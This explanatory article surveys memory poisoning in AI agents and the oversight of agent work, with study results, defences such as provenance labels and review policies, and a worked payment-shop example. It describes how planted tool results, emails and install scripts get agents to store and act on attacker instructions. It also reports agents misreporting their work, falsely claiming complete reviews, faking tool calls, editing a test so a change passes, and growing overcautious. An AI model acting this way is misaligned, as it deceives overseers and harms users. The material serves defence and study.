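In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single poisoned item. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, in which an agent with a memory system handles office files and email, travel, banking and Slack messages. The researchers added an attacker's instruction to the result of one tool call, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals were easy to check, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account.

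The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain instruction, and the second is for an instruction that another model had revised for that memory system, using trial runs in a separate environment.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the agent carried it out | Sequences in which this happened at least once |
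|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% | 46% / 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% | 25% / 30% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% | 17% / 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% | 15% / 40% |
| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 67% |

Four of the five systems stored the poison nearly every time. Mem0 did so less often, possibly because it keeps only the facts that a model extracts from a session. The systems differed more in what they returned. Graphiti keeps the text of each session, but its search returns short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, the store contained the poison word for word, but the search results left it out.

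Even when a session retrieved the plain poisoned instruction, the agent carried it out at most about a quarter of the time. The revised instructions raised this share with every system, most of all with Letta, where it rose from 24% to 64%. How often the agent complies also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved the revised instructions in 38% of later sessions, but the agent acted on them in only 0.3%.

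When a memory system saved a later session or rewrote an old note, it sometimes stored the poisoned instruction again. These copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison, and in 37% to 63% with the revised instructions.

The attack succeeded less often when Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory and mixed all four kinds of work. The agent then carried out the attacker's instruction in at most 5% of later sessions, and never with Letta. With Memora, though, 45% of the runs still had at least one such session.

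None of these tasks involves code and none of the tests included defences, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack on a repository would succeed. They are better evidence that the choice of memory system affects the risk and that a poisoned entry can leave copies behind.

### What happened with coding agents

Cisco found a way to change Claude Code's memory for every project on a developer's machine. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a repository, and the agent offered to install the packages it needed. After the user approved, an installation script in one of the packages overwrote the agent's memory files and changed a setting that makes the harness run a command before every prompt. When asked where to keep the secret key for an online service, the agent then recommended a source file that goes into the repository and gave no warning.

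The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that shape all the model's answers. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic took the user's memories out of the system prompt, which gives them less authority, but a script can still write to the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

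That is a defensible boundary, because a malicious script with the user's rights could do plenty of damage without touching the agent. But the false advice, once stored in memory, would have outlasted the repository it came from. OWASP, a software security organisation, lists memory poisoning among the ten main risks of AI agents. Its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, whose author also worked on the Cisco research, calls the change the right fix for that attack path but warns more broadly that other tools may still trust whatever they find in their memory.

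Gadgil and colleagues tested how Claude Code and Codex respond when the poison is already in their files. They built a workspace for an invented software engineer and planted one of three rules. One told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key to every new Python file. Another required an old version of a package with known security flaws, and the third promoted a credit card. The agents then received ordinary tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model and rule. These are the results for the two rules about code:

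| Model | Added the code that prints the key | Installed the flawed package | Key rule still in the file after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In a separate set of runs, shown in the last column, Opus 4.7 always refused to add the code and left the rule in place. With the credit card rule, it usually told the user that the text looked like an injection and offered to delete it. Asking first is sensible when a user is there to answer, but in an unattended session nobody can, so the rule stays for the next session, which may use a weaker model. The two GPT models were more likely to replace the key rule with one against exposing secrets.

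Opus was much less likely to question the package, which looked like a normal part of setting up a project. It identified the security flaws in only one run out of ten. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but not because it identified the rule as malicious. In one example, it moved the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the installation to the user.

Vaguer bad advice may have less effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. Two coding agents, Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and OpenCode (with two other models), then completed up to 36 tasks in C and C++. Changes in the share of secure results ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six were improvements. In 204 comparisons of a task with and without a planted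 file, the result was secure only without the file in 15 cases and only with it in another 15.

Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The contrast with the flawed package may be because installing a named version is a single concrete step, whereas leaving out checks is a general habit that may conflict with how the model normally writes code. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

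### When the agent writes the poison itself

In both of those studies, the researchers put the text into the files directly. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to make agents overwrite their own memory by showing them outside content, but found this difficult. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, had much more success with an attack called MemGhost, which uses a model trained to write malicious emails. They tested it on 56 cases with personal assistants that read a user's mail. An attack counted as a full success only if the assistant saved a false memory, did not reveal this to the user and acted on the memory in a later session.

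| Assistant | Checking mail in the background | Checking mail at the user's request | At the user's request, and asked to report its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (an open-source agent) with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Assistant built with Claude Code's developer kit, with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Five simpler, handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against either assistant, which may explain why Gadgil and colleagues had no success with theirs. The last column is encouraging because the user only had to ask what the assistant had checked and done. With OpenClaw, the false memory still entered the store in 68% of those cases, but the reply nearly always gave the user a chance to notice. The Claude assistant stored it in only 34% of cases, but in about two thirds of these the reply did not reveal this. Coding agents also read text from strangers in issues and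 pull request comments, a route Zhang and colleagues did not test.

An agent that saves more gives attackers more opportunities. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when it decides to. On average, Hermes stored the poison in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Once stored, the poison influenced a later session in 64.70% of cases with Hermes and 17.40% with OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

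Testing two agents with one model can't show how much each design choice contributes. Still, failure records do involve a tradeoff, because a file that loads in every session delivers false warnings as reliably as true ones.

### Why a failure record makes good cover

None of these experiments planted a false account of a failure. The closest match is a "false precedent", Dash and colleagues' term for an invented record of a successful task. Hermes stored 73% of these, and 35% of the stored records later influenced the agent. OpenClaw stored 32%, and 12% of those later influenced it.

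*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) also used invented successes. A data analysis agent built a store of 110 records, ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts. Those ten accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals across 12 ordinary requests. The figures cover only retrieval, and the attack depended on the agent running code from a document it had read. Still, they show that a few records can make up a large share of what an agent retrieves if they resemble common tasks.

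A false record of failure could be harder to expose than a false record of success. An agent that copies an invented success may run into an error, but agents that obey a false warning never test it, which is an example of the hot stove effect. Missing code doesn't raise suspicion either, because a rejected fix isn't expected to be in the codebase. A false claim that a safeguard caused an outage also makes removing the safeguard look like the cautious choice.

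Software that scans for prompt injection often misses attacks that resemble ordinary facts or experience. The best of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught only 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 84% of those with telltale patterns, such as explicit commands. Adapting the detector to memory attacks did not help.

### Controlling and reviewing what enters the store

A team can begin by restricting what an agent may save. For example, if the agent read text from outside the company during a session, its notes could wait for approval. Vaughan's blog post *Bad Memory*, named after the study, describes a Codex setting that stops sessions with web access or outside tools from generating memories. Such a rule also blocks legitimate lessons, since an agent may learn from a library's documentation why an approach fails.

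Keeping the records on a protected branch, which accepts changes only through pull requests, would help more than restricting the agent. Cisco's script ran with the user's own rights, so restrictions on the agent would not have stopped it. With a protected branch, a script could still alter the developer's local copy, but the edit would not reach colleagues without a pull request. The instruction file needs stricter control than ordinary notes, so that an agent can't promote a doubtful rule as GPT-5.2 did.

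Gadgil et al. and Santos de Moura et al. both recommend that people review changes to these files. A team can use its normal code review for records in the repository, though this takes reviewers' time. That review misses notes that Claude Code or Codex keeps on one person's machine, because they never appear in a pull request. A reviewer also can't tell from the wording whether an outage happened, so the record has to link to the incident or the test log.

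An agent's own report is useful but incomplete. In the study with the planted C and C++ advice, Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode rarely did. OpenCode called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions, but named the file in only four of the final messages. In three of those 18 sessions, the code was insecure even though OpenCode had recognised the attack and the same model had written secure code without the file.

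### Labels, and limits on what a record can do

Provenance labels show a later agent where a record came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes the source, the time and any transformation in a record's provenance. The transformation matters for lessons because a model may write one by summarising a session that included a stranger's comment. If the label names only the agent, the stranger's claim looks like the team's own experience.

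*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents a defence called AM-Sentry that uses such labels. Without it, the paper's own attack on office assistants stored false memories about 98% of the time and had an average activation rate of about 60%. AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on several points, including its origin and type. For origin, a statement by the user scores 1 and an untrusted email 0.2; for type, an instruction scores 1 and a fact 0. The risk is the type score multiplied by (1 − the origin score), and the system rejects any memory with a risk of 0.6 or above.

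An instruction from an untrusted email scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. A claim that the model classifies as a fact has a risk of zero whatever its source, and the model could easily classify "saved keys broke production" as a fact. The system also checks whether a memory is useful, but a warning about an outage would probably pass. The strictest level also checks whether the claim contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry sharply reduced successful attacks and kept the assistants useful.

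Srivastava and He propose a digital signature instead, though the proposal is untested. The agent would sign each record of a task it had completed, and later sessions would ignore unsigned records. This would expose an entry added to the store from outside. It wouldn't help when an honest agent draws a false lesson from a poisoned page, because the agent would sign that lesson too.

AM-Sentry checks memories again when the agent retrieves them, treating them as data rather than commands and removing directives from untrusted sources. This check doesn't suit failure records well. The shop's genuine record begins with a directive, "Do not retry a charge with a new idempotency key", which the check might remove if the record's label were missing. The false record could mislead an agent without giving a directive, since an agent that believes saved keys caused an outage will choose another method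 by itself.

Limiting what any record can authorise is more dependable. Gadgil and colleagues suggest separate tiers, in which less trusted notes can supply facts but can't override safety rules. The harness can enforce part of this, for instance by requiring a person's approval for every package installation, whatever the notes contain. But it can't prevent a false record from influencing choices the agent is allowed to make, such as how to write a retry loop.

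### Testing the claim

A failure record is easier to check than a stored preference, because somebody can often repeat the failure. To check the false entry, an agent can run the shop's test for lost replies on code that uses one saved key per order. The test shows a single charge, so the record at least needs a better explanation. GitHub's agents reportedly caught planted memories in a similar way, by comparing them with the code.

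The agent should use the test from the main branch and run it in an isolated environment without real keys or customer data, because commands that come with a suspicious record may be part of the attack. Some reported failures, such as those that occur only under heavy traffic, are impractical to reproduce. To check those, the team has to rely on monitoring data and the people who handled the incident.

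Ordinary tests may miss a security problem. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 80% to 92% of the results passed the projects' functional tests in every condition, yet about one pair in seven differed in security. An agent should therefore not act on a recorded argument against a safeguard until that safeguard has been tested or a named person has given approval.

### Removing a poisoned record and its copies

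Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback, the ability to undo a bad entry and its effects, "the rarest capability". They describe deletion as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", because a deleted record can survive in material that a system derived from it.

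If the records are in Git, reverting a commit removes the false entry from the main version, but the entry may remain on other branches, in summaries and in colleagues' local notes, and agents may have written code because of it. In the study by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 added the code that prints the login key in 6 of 10 first sessions and in all 10 later ones. The researchers attribute the rise to the earlier file, which already contained the code and made the agent less suspicious. Deleting only the planted rule would have left that code in the file.

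To find such leftovers, a team needs a log of which records each session loaded and what the session then wrote. Suppose the false payment entry was in the store for two weeks, and 12 of the 300 sessions in that time loaded it. With the log, the team can check the commits and notes from those 12 sessions, then any session that loaded one of those notes, instead of examining all 300.

Permission to delete records needs as much protection as permission to write them, because an attacker could also remove a true warning. If someone deleted the shop's genuine record, an agent might write the old payment loop again, though that code would still fail the regression test on the main branch.

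## What the records change for oversight

A team that reviews those 12 sessions is using its logs as evidence of what the agents did. For most agent work, people see only the finished change and a short report, so anyone who has to approve the work, or explain later why it went wrong, depends on what other records the team kept.

### What a finished change leaves out

A commit contains only the code that remained at the end. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. Much of the discarded code may have been fine, since developers also change their minds. But a reviewer who sees only the commit can't tell whether the agent succeeded on the first try or after eight failures, or whether it had read a warning against what it did.

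Suppose the shop's customers are charged twice again in January. The team traces the problem to a commit in which an agent made each payment retry create a new key. The same commit changed the test for lost replies so that the simulated provider always replies. In its final message, the agent correctly reported that all tests passed.

| Question | Commit and final message only | With the transcript and a log of loaded records |
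|---|---|---|
| Had the test failed before the agent changed it? | Unknown | Yes, three times |
| Had the agent read the warning about new keys? | Unknown | Yes, at the start of the session |
| Why did it go ahead? | Unknown | It wrote that the provider now recognises repeated charges, and cited an announcement |
| Was that true? | Nobody knows to ask | Only for shops in a trial programme, which this shop had not joined |

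With or without the records, the team can revert the commit and restore the test within the hour. Without them, it can't tell whether the agent never received the warning, ignored it, or had a reason to think it was out of date. The team will probably add a second, more prominent warning, which would help only if the agent had overlooked the first. With the records, the team can find the kind of cause a blameless postmortem looks for, then correct the condition for reopening the question and require a maintainer's approval for any change to that test.

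The agent's stated reason still needs checking, because a model's explanation can leave out what led to its choice. Here the transcript at least shows that the agent opened the announcement before it edited the test.

### Logs and the agent's own account

The transcript in this example contains two kinds of evidence, which I will call logs and accounts. The logs are the commands, their output and the edits, which the harness captured as they happened. The agent writes the accounts, which include the explanation in this example, final messages, commit messages, progress files and most failure records.

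*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy." The log contained a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old program was still running and the new version had not yet started. Anyone relying on the agent's report would have believed the fix was live, but someone reading the log could have compared the two commits.

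Sometimes the agent's own log isn't enough either. In another of their cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The push had succeeded, but it went to the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in a contributor's copy. The user found the error only by looking at the pull request. To confirm that work has arrived, an overseer needs a record from its intended destination.

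Agents also influence what the log contains. One agent cut a code checker's output down to the line with the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear even when there are errors. More seriously, agents may alter the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites the evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Important logs should therefore go where the agent can't write. Only the operating system's file permissions protect Claude Code's transcripts.

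### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues took a random sample of sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the error, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out such a case.

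In 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of them. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The 22.6% is a share of these episodes, so it can't be compared directly with the 37%, and it leaves out every false report that nobody noticed. The two studies also draw partly on the same sessions.

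Smyth and colleagues measured misreporting by asking agents with 12 models to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Each set fitted in the model's context and contained planted defects. The researchers counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's input. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs.

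| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that disclosed the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. In the last two groups, which make up 80% of the incomplete reviews, users had no warning. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of complete reviews. But agents still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

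The tasks were deliberately demanding because agents rarely overclaimed on simpler ones, so the rates are probably lower in everyday work. But the models were recent, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Given these results and the evidence from real sessions, it is unwise to treat an agent's account as proof.

An agent that wrongly reports success has no reason to write a failure record, so some of the most useful records will never exist. Its false claims can also enter the files that later agents read. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four tasks to a list of six and reported a total of 14. The wrong total also reached the project's status file, and correcting it required a pull request.

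### When the lesson outlives its evidence

Deleting a transcript can leave a lesson without the evidence that supported it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, according to *claude directory*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the program. This clean-up doesn't delete the notes in the agent's automatic memory. Anthropic's *Data usage* also gives 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial customers' data on the company's servers.

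*Episodic memory for coding agents* (Dolezal, 2026) gives an example. An agent's tests fail because they can't reach their database. The agent finds a command that starts the database first. The agent then saves a one-line instruction for later sessions to use that command. A month later the command stops working. The instruction is still there, but the transcript that explained what problem the command had solved may be gone.

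The loss is worse for a failure record. If the shop had kept only "Do not retry a charge with a new key", nobody could later find out whether a test had failed, a maintainer had objected, or the agent had misread an error, or check whether the conditions had changed. The median follow-up task at Wikimedia took more than sixty days, so a transcript kept for thirty could disappear before anyone had repaired the problem.

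A team can extend the retention period, but transcripts may contain passwords, which is a reason not to extend it for every session. A reasonable compromise is to keep full transcripts longer only for incidents or for rules that every agent receives, and otherwise to rely on the output copied into the failure record. The transcript can also contain the instruction files that the session loaded, which are worth saving after an incident because the originals may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

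### Why a test with an empty memory is not enough

A team usually tests an agent before giving it access to important code. If the agent then accumulates notes, its behaviour can change even though the model stays the same.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies. With them, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

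Longer input can also affect a model, so the content of the strategies might not have been the cause. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with agents that browse the web or do simulated household tasks. All seven models carried out more harmful requests after learning from harmless tasks alone. On one web test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The lessons were mostly about how to complete tasks, which may explain why they made the agents less likely to stop.

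Records of refusals instead made the agents safer, but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. A large store of failure records could conceivably make a coding agent too cautious in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday development work. An agent had earlier saved a note on how to run a routine job, such as checking that a service is working, and following the note exposed passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated developer conversations. They tested 20 such jobs on seven combinations of four models and two agent platforms. In all seven, agents exposed passwords more often as the memory grew. With GPT-5.4, the number of jobs that exposed passwords rose to two of 20 on one platform and six of 20 on the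 other. No agent pointed out the problem.

The numbers are small, but the method is worth copying. The researchers froze the memory at several sizes, gave the agent the same tasks each time, and prevented it from saving anything during the test. They also needed a comparison without memory, because when an email assistant worked through an old archive from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over time with or without memory. This happened because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

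The content of the notes matters as well as their number. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made every tested model use its tools worse, while neutral ones had much less effect. A team should therefore repeat its safety tests with a copy of the memory its agents use, and again after a large change to the notes. Adding a rule to a file that loads in every session should get about as much testing as changing the agent's standing instructions, because it has the same effect on the model.

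### A reviewer that has read the same notes

Many teams have a second agent review what the first one wrote. If both read the same records, they can make the same mistake. Suppose the first agent avoids saved keys because of the false entry in the shop's notes. The reviewing agent finds the same entry and approves the change as consistent with the team's experience. Because both agents relied on that entry, their agreement only appears independent.

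A reviewer that trusts the same false records as the agent can miss many more errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 100 changes, and a reviewer with its own information misses 30% of them, so three get through. If four of the 10 errors come from false records that the reviewer also trusts, it misses all four and 30% of the other six, so about six get through. A third agent with the same records would catch few of those four. Using a different model might not help much either, because the error is in the records.

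Copilot's reviews were slightly better with shared memory than without, so hiding all records from the reviewer would go too far. A reviewing agent can instead work in two passes. In the first, it sees only the task, the code and the test results, and writes down its objections. In the second, it reads the records and has to explain why it withdraws any objection. This roughly doubles the work of the review, so it makes most sense for changes involving money, security or data that can't be restored. How much it would help is unknown.

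A reviewing agent's account of its own work also needs checking. A program can compare the list of changed files with the files the agent opened, and reject a claim of complete review if any changed file was left unopened. Passing this check doesn't prove that the agent understood the code, but it is a useful minimum. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 83% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't.

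### Verdicts that turn into permissions

A record can also gain more authority than its author had. Suppose a reviewing agent writes "Approved: safe to retry" in the notes, and three months later another agent reads this as a decision by the payments team. Neither agent lied, but the reviewing agent didn't record who approved the change or exactly what they approved. Ding and colleagues describe this as a general property of lasting memory, in which stored information can come to authorise later actions without anyone re-examining it.

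Exceptions are prone to the same problem. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers rose sharply. In a codebase, a maintainer might let an agent skip the test for lost replies once because the provider's test system is down. If the note reads "The lost-reply test can be skipped", it makes that one-time permission permanent. Notes on what earlier checks caught can also affect how later agents treat those checks.

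A record of a decision should therefore state whether a person or an agent made it, which change it covered and when it expires. For the skipped test, the record could read, "Jana Novak allowed pull request 871 to merge without the lost-reply test on 3 November, because the provider's test system was down. This does not apply to other changes." Even with such a record, the harness should look for a current approval in the system that manages approvals and ignore any permission in the notes.

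### Who may write, correct and delete

These problems grow when a whole team shares one memory. In August 2026, Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which gives a team's agents access to shared conversations, procedures, documents and a map of the code. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four levels of access for each item: private, open to the team, restricted to certain users, roles or agents, or assigned to one agent. New items are private until somebody shares them, and procedures must be reviewed before they are shared.

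Those rules determine who may read an item. Kerner found no process in Tencent's documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for resolving contradictory facts stored by two agents. Several developers had raised the same points within hours of the launch. One noted that a wrong fact now reaches every colleague's agent, even when the colleague never saw the session it came from.

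The criticism concerns the documentation of a new product, and Kerner doesn't report any harm. Team Memory also has some of the features needed to correct mistakes. According to AAP's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, a company announcement, each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. With these, a team could mark an item as wrong and look up which agents had used it, but people have to decide who is responsible for doing so.

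It makes sense to separate the rights to propose a failure record, to approve it for other agents, and to settle contradictions between records. Any agent or developer should be able to propose one, because a strict rule would lose useful warnings. The people responsible for the affected code should hold the other two rights. They may be able to settle a contradiction about how the code behaves by running a test, but only the person who made a team decision can confirm what was decided.

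Corrections should leave the old version in place, as with decision records. An investigator may need to know what an agent read in an earlier session, and the corrected text alone would be misleading. Deletion should be rarer than correction, since it removes the evidence along with the warning. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists quarantine as a separate function of a memory. A quarantined record no longer reaches any agent, but people can still inspect it. Quarantine is usually better than deletion for a record that is wrong or suspicious. Passwords and personal data are the main exception, because keeping them does harm even if no agent reads them.

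### How much people can review

Maintainers may not have time for all this. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 records a week, of which 20 are wrong. Checking a record against its log takes six minutes, and a careful reviewer recognises 90% of the wrong ones. Thirty of the records concern payments or security, or load in every session. Six of these 30 are wrong, and each of the 30 will be read in 50 sessions the following week. The other 170 include 14 wrong records, and each of the 170 will be read in two sessions. If nobody catches the wrong records, they will be read 328 times that week (6 × 50 + 14 × 2).

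| What people review | Records checked | Hours | Wrong records found | Readings of wrong records prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 20 | 18 | 295 |
| A random 20% | 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 59 |
| The 30 important records and a random 10% of the rest | 47 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 273 |

Reviewing every record takes half of one person's working week. Reviewing only the important records and a few others takes less than a quarter of that time and prevents 92% as many misleading readings as full review does. This approach misses most of the wrong records, but few agents will see those. The result assumes that a small group of records gets most of the readings. If every record were equally likely to be wrong and to be read, choosing the important ones would be no better than sampling at random.

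Reviewers can also use a random sample to measure how good the records are. If they find four wrong records among 40, the true share is probably between 4% and 23%. One week's estimate is imprecise, but combining several weeks makes it useful. Sampling is also good at finding repeated faults. If a badly worded instruction produces ten faulty records in a week, a 20% sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A single dangerous record has only a 20% chance of being sampled, so all the important records need review.

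Software could reduce the load further. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in an agent's report with the log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound ones. The same model found 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. If the detector worked equally well on failure records, it would flag about 21 of the 200, including 17 of the 20 wrong ones. People could check the flagged records in about two hours.

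That estimate is optimistic. The researchers tested the detector on reports from public projects, and they caution that their judgements may share some of its errors. The detector also needs the log, so it can't check a lesson if the transcript is gone. And a record can describe a failed run accurately and still forbid too much, as "Do not use retries" did. A team that uses a detector should keep reviewing the important records in full and take its random sample from the records the detector passed, because only that sample can reveal what the detector misses.
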